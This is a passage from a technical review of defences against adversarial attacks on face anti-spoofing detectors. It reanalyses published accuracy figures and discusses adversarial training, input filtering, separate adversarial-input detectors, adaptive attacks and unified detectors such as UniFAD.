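Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from clean images, and they call the loss of clean accuracy unacceptable in face anti-spoofing. But the pattern in the numbers suggests a different explanation.

The value 79.27% appears for two networks in the table and for a third, ResNet-50, trained against patch attacks. It is also the share of spoofs in the test data. Chen and colleagues used WMCA's standard "grandtest" split, whose test set has 27,740 images, including 5,750 real faces, according to *Understanding Cross Domain Presentation Attack Detection for Visible Face Recognition* (Hamblin, Nikhal and Riggan, 2021). The other 21,990 images, or 79.27%, are spoofs.

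A detector that called every image a spoof would therefore have a clean accuracy of 79.27%. Its adversarial accuracy would be 100%, because all the perturbed images are spoofs. CMFL and the patch-trained ResNet-50 match both figures. ResNet-18 has the same clean accuracy but accepted 2.74% of the perturbed spoofs. If CMFL and ResNet-50 did reject everything, they would lock out every real user, even though their loss of accuracy looks mild.

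### Detectors that accept ordinary spoofs

Real faces make up the other 20.73% of the test set, so a detector that accepted every clean image would score 20.73%. Chen and colleagues report 28 adversarially trained baselines on WMCA, which are versions of DepthNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and CMFL, including those trained against patches. Twenty-four have a clean accuracy between 20.77% and 34.94%, and the other four are at 79.17% or 79.27%. A real trade-off would be unlikely to leave such a wide gap between two groups, with one starting near the share of real faces and the other close to the share of spoofs.

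The class shares also limit how many clean spoofs each detector can have caught. If $a$ is the share of real faces it accepts and $b$ the share of clean spoofs it rejects, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = 0.2073\,a + 0.7927\,b$$

DepthNet's clean accuracy was 25.43%. Even if it misclassified every live face, it could have rejected at most 32.1% of ordinary spoofs, so it accepted at least two in three. It rejected 99.87% of perturbed spoofs, so an attacker would do better to leave the perturbation out.

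The 99.87% therefore does not measure robustness. The budget always permits an unchanged image, so DepthNet's accuracy against the best attack can't exceed 32.1%, its accuracy on unchanged images. The attack used in the test was evidently less effective than leaving the images unchanged.

A likely explanation is that these networks learned to detect the perturbation instead of the spoof. Chen and colleagues consider only attacks that make a spoof pass as real, so they may have perturbed only the spoofs when training the baselines. If so, the perturbation would be a perfect sign of a spoof in training, and the network could ignore everything else. It would then accept an unperturbed printed photo.

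Class imbalance could explain the opposite failure. Adding a perturbed copy of every spoof would reduce real faces from about 21% to about 12% of the training images, so guessing "spoof" would be correct more often during training. Chen and colleagues warn that too many adversarial examples can unbalance the data. But they do not describe how they mixed the images for the baselines, so both explanations are inferences from the scores.

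The choice of threshold may have made the results worse. Chen and colleagues say they used the "optimal" threshold on a validation set, but not what it optimised. Any detector can reach about 79% accuracy on WMCA if its threshold is so high that it rejects every input, so a threshold chosen for clean accuracy is very unlikely to have produced 25%.

### Are the milder losses more reliable?

The eight adversarially trained versions of FAS-wrapper and PatchNet have clean accuracies between 51.38% and 74.16%, all below the 79.27% that a detector would get by rejecting everyone. Their results still look more like a normal trade-off, because the larger perturbation budget always lowers clean accuracy more. The FAS-wrapper version with 73.83% clean accuracy detected at most 93.1% of ordinary spoofs, but 99.04% of perturbed ones. The same calculation shows that all eight versions detected perturbed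 spoofs more often than ordinary ones, so they may have partly learned the same shortcut.

On 3DMask, one version of DepthNet has a clean accuracy of 68.45%, and the other three have 31.40%, 31.44% and 31.88%. The first figure plus any of the others is about 100%, as it would be if the first version rejected everything and the others accepted every clean image. The class shares are harder to check here because Chen and colleagues made their own split from individual frames. According to *NAS-FAS* (2020), which introduced the dataset, 25% of the videos are real, but the share of real frames in the split could be closer to 31.5%. Training against a related attack, DI-FGSM, gave a clean accuracy of 71.18%, so at least one baseline may have done slightly better than giving every image the same answer.

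Chen and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC) on 3DMask, which is the chance that a random real face scores higher than a random spoof. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and guessing gives 50%. Eight adversarially trained versions of DepthNet and CMFL scored between 68.00% and 80.63%, averaging 75.1%. A network that detected only perturbations would score about 75% on an equal mix of ordinary and perturbed spoofs, because it would rank every perturbed spoof below the real faces and guess on the ordinary ones. The match between these figures could be a coincidence, since Chen and colleagues do not say which images the AUC covers.

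In their physical test, DepthNet classified only 8.70% of ordinary images correctly after training against patches, compared with 85.96% after ordinary training. Reversing every answer would have raised the patch-trained version's accuracy to 91.30%, higher than that of the ordinarily trained version.

These results are therefore poor evidence that adversarial training must ruin a spoof detector, though they show that it can fail badly in one setup. Chen and colleagues also average clean and adversarial accuracy, which makes such failures hard to see. A detector that rejected everyone would average 89.64% on WMCA, almost the same as AdvFAS's 89.67% with DepthNet.

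Chen and colleagues could still be right that adversarial training reduces accuracy too much. The US government's tests of spoof detectors allow at most 5% of real users to be rejected, so even the average 7.59-point loss on CIFAR-10 could make a good product fail if most of the added errors were rejections of real users. Spoof detection may also depend more on fragile texture than object recognition does, which would make the loss larger. A fair test would train a detector on clean and perturbed images of both real faces and spoofs, then report its accuracy separately for real users, ordinary spoofs and perturbed spoofs.

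### Filtering the input

Instead of using adversarial training, a developer can try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the detector. JPEG compression, blurring and resizing discard fine detail, and a faint perturbation may disappear with it. These filters take little computation and leave the detector unchanged.

These filters work best against an attacker who doesn't know about them, because one who does can include the filter among the distortions in expectation over transformation, the method Zhang and colleagues used against a camera. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) describes this method as the standard way to counter such filters.

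Filters also performed poorly in Shapira and colleagues' tests on face matchers. Defences designed for other attacks raised accuracy by at most 6.0% against the team's new semantic attack. One of them, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to reconstruct it without the perturbation. It worked against an earlier attack, DiffPrivate, but made the new attack more effective. DiffPrivate seems to rely partly on faint pixel changes, which purification can remove, while the new attack changes visible features of the face.

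In spoof detection, the filter may remove evidence of a spoof along with the perturbation. Suppose a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 levels and lowers the next by 8. Averaging the two pixels cancels the perturbation, but it would also cancel a moiré pattern that alternates between the same pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz describe limiting such damage in face verification by purifying only the images that a separate test has flagged as adversarial, so the defence depends on that test.

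### Varying the training images

Data augmentation makes random changes to the training images, such as shifting or rotating them, so that the network relies less on incidental details. It takes far less computation than adversarial training because it needs no gradients with respect to the image. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Bousnina and colleagues as proposing eight augmentation techniques to defend spoof detectors, but the experimental results are less encouraging.

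Bousnina (2021), in *Biometric authentication systems’ security*, a doctoral thesis, compared eight settings: no augmentation, six individual techniques, and all six together. The detector was a VGG-16 network adapted to images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the pixel attack changed nine pixels of each spoof. The table gives the percentage of spoofs that the detector still caught under attack:

| Augmentation | 3DMAD | CASIA | Replay-Attack | ROSE-Youtu |
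|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.00 | 29.63 | 73.50 | 39.56 |
| Shifting | 98.00 | 45.37 | 84.44 | 47.43 |
| Flipping | 87.00 | 37.04 | 82.62 | 54.93 |
| Shearing | 77.00 | 34.63 | 71.88 | 58.26 |
| Changing colour channels | 75.00 | 30.74 | 73.25 | 57.17 |
| Rotating | 0.00 | 35.00 | 77.12 | 49.78 |
| Zooming | 41.00 | 29.07 | 63.12 | 39.27 |
| All six | 48.00 | 27.41 | 66.38 | 36.35 |

Augmentation helped on ordinary images. On CASIA, using all six techniques raised clean accuracy from 83.52% to 96.02%. But under attack, the same combination did worse than no augmentation on all four datasets. Shifting and flipping each helped against attacks on all four, but even with shifting, more than half of the attacked spoofs on CASIA and ROSE-Youtu passed as real faces.

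Some of these differences may be chance. The detector trained on Replay-Attack with all six techniques caught 41.75% of attacked spoofs after 40,000 training steps and 66.38% after 50,000, although its accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. A ten-point difference between two techniques on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one works better. Bousnina concludes that the experiments did not show augmentation to be an effective protection.

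A more specialised kind of augmentation adds artificial signs of an attack to images of real faces and labels the altered images as spoofs. *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* (2024) uses it to imitate both physical spoofs and digital manipulation, and reports much better detection of attack types missing from the training data. However, the simulated signs are not optimised against the detector, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the detector would resist an attacker who can use its gradients.

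## Can a separate detector screen out adversarial inputs?

A separate detector can catch many standard attacks, but most of the detectors that researchers have re-tested failed against perturbations designed to evade them. One of the newest still misses more than half of such attacks, while wrongly rejecting about 5% of ordinary images. Researchers reported good results in 2024 for two methods made specifically for faces, but those results do not show that either would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

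A separate adversarial-input detector is appealing because, unlike adversarial training, it leaves the spoof detector unchanged. It runs alongside the spoof detector and only has to detect whether someone has perturbed the image.

### What gives a perturbation away

The most direct method is to train a second network to tell perturbed images from ordinary ones. This network relies on the pattern left by the attacks it was trained on, which a different attack may not leave. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a network of this kind that reads the internal layers of an image classifier. It caught 99% of perturbations from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger C&W attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of unperturbed images.

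*Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* trains a classifier without examples of any particular attack. The method adds three hand-designed noise patterns to real faces, and the classifier learns to spot the local colour abnormalities that result. The classifier detected adversarial faces from ten unseen attacks.

Other detectors use statistics of the protected network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its decision. Ordinary images of one class tend to have similar features, so a perturbed print that the network calls "real" may sit far from the real faces in the training data. Kernel density estimation measures this with

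$$D(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features, $X_t$ contains the training images of the class that the network chose, and $\sigma$ sets how near counts as near. A training image at distance $\sigma$ contributes 0.37 to the average, and one at twice that distance only 0.02. The detector flags images with a low $D(x)$.

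Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat surface, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid volume eight times as many. If an image has 10 neighbours within a certain distance and 40 within twice that distance, its local dimension is about 2. With 320 instead of 40, it would be about 5. The idea is that a perturbation pushes an image off the surface where ordinary images lie, into a region where its neighbours spread out in more directions.

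Such statistics can depend on quirks of a dataset. One detector found that perturbed images of handwritten digits had unusually large values in their least important principal components (the directions in which the images vary least). Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always black but which the attack had changed slightly. On CIFAR-10 photos, the difference disappeared. Kernel density also failed there, because 80% of the perturbed images had a higher density than their originals. Face datasets with uniform backgrounds could contain similar false clues.

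The remaining group of detectors compares the network's outputs before and after a transformation, such as blurring the image, reducing the number of brightness levels or adding noise. These detectors rely on the transformation disrupting adversarial perturbations. Suppose blurring changes a real face's score from 0.95 to 0.93 and a perturbed print's from 0.90 to 0.35. A detector that flags any change above 0.2 would catch the print. Instead of transforming the image, a variant based on dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies between runs.

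This signal may be weaker in spoof detection than in object recognition. Blurring also removes spoof traces such as moiré, so the print's score might stay high, and the detector would not flag the print.

### What a second model costs

When the two models run in series, a user has to pass both. Suppose the spoof detector wrongly rejects 5% of real users and the adversarial-input detector 2%, and their errors are independent. A real user passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the two models together reject 6.9% of real users. If both models tend to fail on the same people, for instance those in poor light, the total could be as low as 5%. If they never fail on the same person, the total is 7%.

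Rejecting a total of 6.9% of real users would exceed the 5% limit in the US government's tests. To stay within that limit with the same adversarial-input detector, the spoof detector could reject at most 1 − 0.95/0.98, or about 3.1%, of real users. Lowering its threshold to reach that rate would let in more ordinary spoofs.

Most alarms will also be false if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 in every million login attempts are perturbed spoofs. A detector with a 2% false alarm rate would flag about 20,000 real users to catch at most 10 attackers. An operator could ask for a passcode after an alarm, but could not treat the alarm as evidence of fraud.

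A second network of the same size doubles the memory. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and takes up around 45 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so two need about 90 megabytes. If each network takes 20 milliseconds, a real user waits 40 milliseconds when they run one after the other. Running them in parallel avoids most of the extra delay but requires enough spare computing power. Repeated tests take much longer. On the same assumptions, a dropout test with 30 runs would bring the total to 620 milliseconds.

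An adversarial-input detector that reads the spoof detector's internal features can also become useless when the spoof detector is replaced. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts such a detector to the new network. Overall, this worked better than training a new detector from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when very little data was available.

### When the attacker plans for the detector

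*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that someone constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Against two models in series, the attacker needs a perturbation that satisfies two conditions at once:

$$f(x+\delta) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad g(x+\delta) < \kappa$$

Here $f$ is the spoof detector's score, $g$ is the adversarial-input detector's score, and $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are their thresholds. A standard attack optimizes only $f$, so the second detector may flag its images only because the attacker didn't try to keep $g$ low. Keeping $g$ below $\kappa$ rules out some perturbations, but many others usually remain because an image has tens of thousands of pixel values.

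Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen newer defences, including several detectors, and weakened all of them. The table shows the share of perturbed images that four of the detectors caught. The first column of figures gives the results for attacks that ignored the detector, except for noise comparison, where it gives the developers' claimed rate.

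| Detector | Images | Caught before | Caught under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Handwritten digits | 98% | 0% |
| Extra "adversarial" class | Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 0% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 2% |
| Noise comparison | CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 0% |

The noise comparison shows why the earlier results were misleading. Some standard attacks stop as soon as the network's decision changes, which leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that a little noise reverses the change. Others continue until the network is far more confident than it would be about an ordinary image. The detector looked for this instability and excess confidence, but adversarial examples need not have either. An attacker can instead aim for the confidence and stability of an ordinary image.

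Developers had already tried adaptive attacks on nearly all of the thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks were often needlessly complicated or built around a goal that differed from defeating the full defence. A developer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it works, especially after only one attempt.

Two kinds of detector held up somewhat better. With a detector based on dropout, the attacker had to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though they were still invisible. Adversarially trained detectors kept part of their robustness. In one version, the share of images handled correctly under attack fell from 55% to 37%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. That was still worse than ordinary adversarial training without a detector.

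Keeping the detector secret could stop some outside attackers, but it would be risky to depend on it. Carlini and Wagner simulated an attacker who knew the type of defence and trained a substitute on different images from the same dataset. Perturbations computed on the substitute succeeded 98% of the time against the extra-class detector. Most outsiders would have less suitable data, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

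Standard test suites can't establish whether a detector works either. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches for an attack suited to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a standard test suite, and it did about as well on the rest. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

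### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

It seems easier to notice that an image is suspicious than to classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system $f$ that outputs either a class or a rejection, written $\bot$. The system fails on an image $x$ with label $y$ if it gets the original wrong or if a permitted perturbation produces a wrong answer that it doesn't reject:

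$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\big]\Big]$$

where $d$ is any proper measure of distance. If this failure rate is $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$, then it is possible to build a classifier that never rejects anything and whose failure rate at distance $\epsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$.

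Suppose the system is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and someone submits an image $\hat{x}$ that differs from an original $x$ by at most 4 levels.

1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within 4 levels of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and use the class of that image.

The search must succeed, because the system accepts $x$, which is within 4 levels of $\hat{x}$. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from $x$, so the system either rejects it or classifies it correctly. Since the search returns only an image that the system accepts, the answer is correct.

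Nobody could run this search exhaustively, because 49,152 pixel values with nine options each give a number of candidate images about 47,000 digits long. Smarter search methods exist, but none is guaranteed to succeed on a deep network. The theorem also holds in reverse, so a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields an equally impractical detector robust at $\epsilon$. Rejection can thus double the perturbation budget that a defence withstands. It can't do much more unless someone finds a way to gain robustness from enormous computation.

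The theorem gives a quick check on strong claims. One CIFAR-10 detector's published results implied 75% robust accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. By the theorem, that would yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any in existence. None of their developers had claimed such a breakthrough, so they had probably tested against weak attacks.

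Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. The noise-comparison detector was one of the two that passed, with an implied robust accuracy of 66%, compared with 79% for the best classifier at half the distance, but the adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The theorem does not rule out good detectors, and it leaves open whether vast computation could make classifiers more robust. Tramèr doubts that it could, because current evidence suggests that the limiting factor is data. The proof also doesn't cover patches. It relies on two small changes adding up to one change of at most twice the size, but a patch on the forehead and another on the chin do not make a single larger patch.

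Spoof detection is simpler than the general case in that the attacker gains only if the system accepts a spoof, so rejecting an image as adversarial is as good as rejecting it as a spoof. If a spoof detector and an adversarial-input detector together stopped every perturbed spoof within a budget, the pair would already be a robust spoof detector at that full budget, with no search required. A claim to have built such a pair therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to have solved robust spoof detection.

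### A verifier trained against adaptive attacks

Newer detectors are trained against adaptive attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) describe a verifier that starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, they generate images that fool the classifier and are designed to fool the verifier too, and teach the verifier to recover the correct class. In use, the classifier picks a class, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that class too low a probability.

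The thresholds were set to reject about 5% of unperturbed images, and the actual rate was between 5.1% and 5.6% on three datasets of small photos. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, between 51% and 58% of successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier. Four older types of detector, each facing an attack designed for it, let through 97% to 100%. Without the adaptive training, the verifier did no better than these older detectors.

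This is a real improvement, but it would not be enough to secure a door. At those rates, an attacker with three independent tries would get past the verifier between 88% and 92% of the time. The verifier was also about 8 percentage points less accurate than the classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so adversarial training reduces accuracy here too, even though the classifier is unchanged.

Changing the measure of perturbation size made the results worse on two of the datasets. An attack with an $L_2$ budget of 3.0 got past the verifier about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but 38% of the time on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 allows a much larger change. On a 96 × 96 image, STL-10's original size, the same change gives 5.2, so the budget allows a smaller one.

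### Detectors made for faces

Glasses or stickers that fool a face matcher are hard to detect by appearance alone, because real users wear glasses too. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) addresses the same problem for makeup by comparing the new image with the stored photo of the person the user claims to be. In *Detection of Adversarial Facial Accessory Presentation Attacks Using Local Face Differential*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2024) apply this idea by comparing features from each region of the face separately, then combining the differences with weights that adapt to the input.

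For example, an impostor's printed glasses may cause the matcher to identify the whole face as the victim's, but the impostor's mouth and chin still differ from those in the victim's stored photo. An honest user who has bought new glasses should differ from their own stored photo mainly around the eyes.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on a database with several kinds of adversarial example, accessory, lighting and camera. They report that it generalised to kinds it had not been trained on and did better than existing detectors of either spoofs or adversarial examples. It may be less useful against accessories that target the spoof detector, because if an attacker puts printed glasses on a mask of the victim, the mask's mouth and chin will match the stored photo well.

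*SCPAD* (Dang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses a physical signal to catch both ordinary and perturbed spoofs. Printed photos and screens reflect or emit light differently from skin, and the researchers found that this difference remains in perturbed images. Their method magnifies the difference by converting each image to a specially designed colour space, HSCbb, then extracts colour texture and passes it to a shallow convolutional network. They report better results than the leading methods on adversarial faces and competitive results on ordinary spoofs.

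Neither paper's abstract gives error rates or mentions adaptive attacks. This matters especially for *SCPAD*, because a standard attack isn't designed to remove an optical difference that its target network ignores. An attacker who knew about the colour conversion could include it in the calculation, much as Carlini and Wagner treated a blurring filter as one more layer of the network. The optical difference should be harder to fake through a camera, where the attacker has to work with light from real paper or a real screen, than in an injection attack, where it is only a pattern of pixel values.

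Cai and colleagues' texture-based deep forest also needs to be tested against attacks that don't use gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks can work as well or better when a defence hides its gradients.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several patch defences against adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed SAC but left PAD largely unaffected. Both defences protect object detectors, so the result does not transfer directly to faces, but it suggests that a detector for accessories could work if it relies on a signal that the attacker can't remove without weakening the patch.

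## Can one network learn to catch both spoofs and adversarial images?

One network can learn to detect both ordinary spoofs and ready-made adversarial images, and the newest networks make very few errors on the most widely used benchmark. But the adversarial images in these tests are altered photos of real people, and none of the datasets includes perturbations computed against the detector under test. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a network would reject a spoof with a perturbation optimised to fool it.

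### Specialist detectors miss each other's attacks

A single network would avoid the extra delay and false rejections of detectors placed in series. In *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2021) first tested whether existing detectors could catch every type of attack. Their GrandFake dataset contains 341,738 real faces and 447,674 attack images of 25 types: 13 types of spoof, six of digital manipulation, such as face swaps, and six of adversarial attack.

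For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold at which it wrongly flagged 0.2% of real faces, then measured the share of attacks it caught. That 0.2% limit is much stricter than the 5% limit in the US government's tests.

FaceGuard, an earlier detector from the same team, specialises in adversarial faces and learns from examples that a generator network produces during training. FFD specialises in digital manipulation and SSR-FCN in spoofs. LightGBM is a method for combining their scores, and UniFAD is the team's own unified network. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught:

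| Detector | Adversarial | Manipulated | Spoofs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceGuard | 99.91 | 22.28 | 0.58 | 29.64 |
| FFD | 9.49 | 94.57 | 1.25 | 34.55 |
| SSR-FCN | 0.25 | 0.76 | 93.19 | 22.71 |
| FaceGuard, retrained on all types | 99.86 | 41.56 | 4.35 | 56.69 |
| FFD, retrained on all types | 76.06 | 91.32 | 87.43 | 68.25 |
| SSR-FCN, retrained on all types | 8.23 | 27.67 | 89.19 | 43.26 |
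| LightGBM | 76.25 | 81.28 | 88.52 | 85.97 |
| UniFAD | 92.56 | 97.21 | 98.76 | 94.73 |

FaceGuard caught nearly every adversarial face but fewer than one spoof in 100, while SSR-FCN did well on spoofs but poorly on adversarial faces. Retraining on all 25 attack types helped FFD a great deal, but FaceGuard still missed most spoofs and SSR-FCN still missed most adversarial faces. SSR-FCN also became slightly worse at detecting spoofs, its original task.

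Retrained FFD's score in the overall column is lower than its score in any of the three categories, which would be impossible if the same threshold applied throughout. Deb and colleagues may have set a separate threshold for each category, so it is safer to compare scores within a column than across a row.

### Combining the scores of three detectors

Score fusion keeps the specialist detectors and combines their scores. In this work, a score near 1 means an attack, the opposite of the convention used so far. If an adversarial face gets 0.95 from FaceGuard, 0.10 from FFD and 0.05 from SSR-FCN, the highest score is 0.95, the average 0.37, the median 0.10 and the lowest 0.05. Only taking the highest score preserves FaceGuard's detection, because the other two detectors give the face low scores.

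Taking the highest score caught 73.89% of attacks overall, and taking the lowest caught 7.22%. One reason the highest score didn't catch more is that any of the three detectors can raise a false alarm. To keep the total at 0.2% of real faces, each detector could flag only about 0.067% if their false alarms were independent, and a threshold that strict misses more attacks.

At least one of the fusion results looks wrong. Deb and colleagues report that averaging the scores caught 38.23% of attacks and that adding them caught 69.21%. The sum of three scores is three times their average, so both rules rank the images in the same order and should catch the same attacks at the same false alarm rate.

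LightGBM did best among the fusion methods. It trains a series of small decision trees on the three scores, so it can learn, for example, that a high FaceGuard score matters even when the other two are low. It caught 85.97% of attacks overall. It took 17.9 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, compared with 2.6 milliseconds for UniFAD.

### How learning one task can interfere with another

When one network learns two tasks, both adjust the same parameters. Let $L_s$ be the loss on spoofs and $L_a$ the loss on adversarial images, with gradients $g_s$ and $g_a$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that aims to lower the sum of the two losses changes the spoof loss by approximately

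$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\left(\|g_s\|^2 + g_s \cdot g_a\right)$$

If the gradients point in sufficiently opposite directions, the second term is negative and outweighs the first. For example, with $g_s = (1, 0)$ and $g_a = (-2, 1)$, the step lowers the adversarial loss by about $3\eta$ but raises the spoof loss by about $\eta$, so the network improves on average while getting worse at detecting spoofs.

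Deb and colleagues looked at the features of a small network they had trained on all 25 types, rather than measuring these gradients. The average features of spoofs had little in common with those of adversarial faces, which makes sense because glossy paper and faint digital noise leave very different traces. But images from two face generators resembled certain adversarial faces more than they resembled other manipulated faces, probably because generator networks had produced both.

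### How UniFAD groups the attacks

UniFAD uses these similarities to decide which attacks should share parameters:

1. Train an ordinary network with four convolutional layers to separate real faces from all 25 types of attack.
2. For each type, average the features that this network extracts from its images.
3. Sort the 25 averages into four groups with k-means clustering.
4. Build a new network in which every image passes through two shared layers and then through four separate branches, one per group.
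5. Train each branch to separate real faces from the attacks in its own group, using equal numbers of both.
6. Combine the four branch scores in a final layer that gives the decision.

The clustering step looks for the groups $P_1$ to $P_4$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \sum_{z \in P_i} \|z - \mu_i\|^2$$

where $z$ is the average feature list of one attack type and $\mu_i$ is the centre of group $i$. Suppose there were only two features and two groups, with prints at (9, 1), masks at (8, 2), FGSM at (1, 8) and PGD at (2, 9). Grouping prints with masks and FGSM with PGD gives a total of 2. Grouping prints with FGSM and masks with PGD gives 99, so k-means would choose the first arrangement.

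On GrandFake, all 13 spoof types ended up in one group. FGSM and PGD shared a group with StyleGAN, which generates entirely artificial faces, and another group mixed adversarial and manipulated faces. Spoofs and adversarial images therefore share only the first two layers and the final decision layer. UniFAD is one network, but it avoids much of the conflict between the two tasks by using separate layers for them in between.

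All parts of the new network train together on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{final}} + \sum_{t=1}^{4} L_t$$

where $L_{\text{final}}$ measures errors in the final decision and $L_t$ errors in branch $t$. The final loss adjusts the whole network, while a branch's own loss leaves the shared layers unchanged. The branch for adversarial noise never has to learn what a silicone mask looks like. An earlier design, MixNet, also uses branches but teaches each one to label attacks from other groups as real. With UniFAD's four groups, MixNet caught 90.07% of attacks.

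### Where the improvement comes from

Deb and colleagues removed parts of the design to see how much each contributed:

| Design | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| One network without branches | 63.89% |
| Four random groups, no shared layers | 53.95% |
| Three groups by category, no shared layers | 86.17% |
| Four k-means groups, no shared layers | 89.67% |
| Three groups by category, shared layers | 92.44% |
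| Four k-means groups, shared layers (UniFAD) | 94.73% |

The branches hold most of the parameters, so UniFAD is nearly four times as large as the network without branches. The improvement depends on grouping similar attacks together rather than on size alone, since four branches with random groups did worse than the single network.

Clustering accounts for only part of the rise from 86.17% to 94.73%, because the better design also adds shared layers. When both groupings use shared layers, k-means beats a simple division into spoofs, manipulations and adversarial faces by only 2.3 points, and some of that may come from its one extra branch.

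UniFAD caught more spoofs than the specialized spoof detector, but relying on a single decision made it worse at catching adversarial faces. It missed 7.44% of them, compared with 0.09% for FaceGuard. Most of its failures on digital attacks involved perturbations too faint to see.

The branches also help identify the kind of attack. By comparing an image's features with the training averages, UniFAD identified the correct category for 97.37% of attacks and the exact type for 75.81%. An operator could use the category to choose a response, such as asking for better lighting after a suspected print or checking the data path after a suspected digital attack.

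The detection rate fell to an average of 80.68% on attack types missing from the training data. This was still the best result in the comparison, ahead of 71.04% for the modified MixNet and 61.76% for LightGBM. But the test held out only about a third of the types in each group, so the network had always trained on attacks similar to the missing ones. For example, it might be tested on PGD after training on FGSM.

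### Perturbations aimed at a different network

The adversarial faces in GrandFake are perturbed photos of real people. Deb and colleagues chose six methods, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, because they successfully evade face recognition systems such as ArcFace. None of the perturbations targeted UniFAD or any other spoof detector.

GrandFake also contains no perturbed prints or masks, which an intruder would use. A perturbed print might be easier for UniFAD to catch than an ordinary adversarial face, because the spoof branch and the adversarial branches could each detect a signal. This is an argument for joint training, but it assumes that the attacker does not try to suppress both signals.

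An attacker with access to the network could do exactly that. The four branches feed a single final score, so PGD can follow the gradient of that score and push against all of them at once. UniFAD's training does not prepare it for this. It minimises the loss on perturbations that someone computed beforehand,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta_0, \text{attack})\big]$$

where $\delta_0$, unlike the perturbations in adversarial training, stays the same however the parameters $\theta$ change. Neither the main paper nor its supplement reports an attack on UniFAD.

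Similar designs have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner completely evaded the digit classifier that has an extra class for adversarial images, and UniFAD's branches are a more elaborate version of the same idea. A face detector may be harder to fool than a digit classifier, but only an attack on UniFAD itself would show whether it is.

### Datasets that combine physical and digital attacks

GrandFake merged existing datasets, so most people in it appear in only some kinds of attack. In *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this lets a network learn irrelevant differences in identity or background. Their dataset, UniAttackData, starts from videos of 1,800 people and adds prints, replays, six kinds of digital editing and six kinds of adversarial attack for the same people, so recognising a person or a room doesn't help a network tell whether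 an image is an attack. The dataset was then used in a competition, and *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024) reports that 133 teams registered and 13 reached the final stage.

UniAttackData contains adversarial perturbations, but Fang and colleagues applied them to live videos, not to prints or replays. They do not name the model the perturbations were meant to fool. The dataset's larger successor, UniAttackData+, increases the number of adversarial methods to 16. Eleven alter pixels, including PGD and AutoAttack, and five alter broader features of the image. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* describes each method but does not name a target model in its account of the dataset.

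The missing detail matters because a perturbation computed against an object classifier or a face matcher may leave recognisable noise without raising the spoof detector's "real" score.

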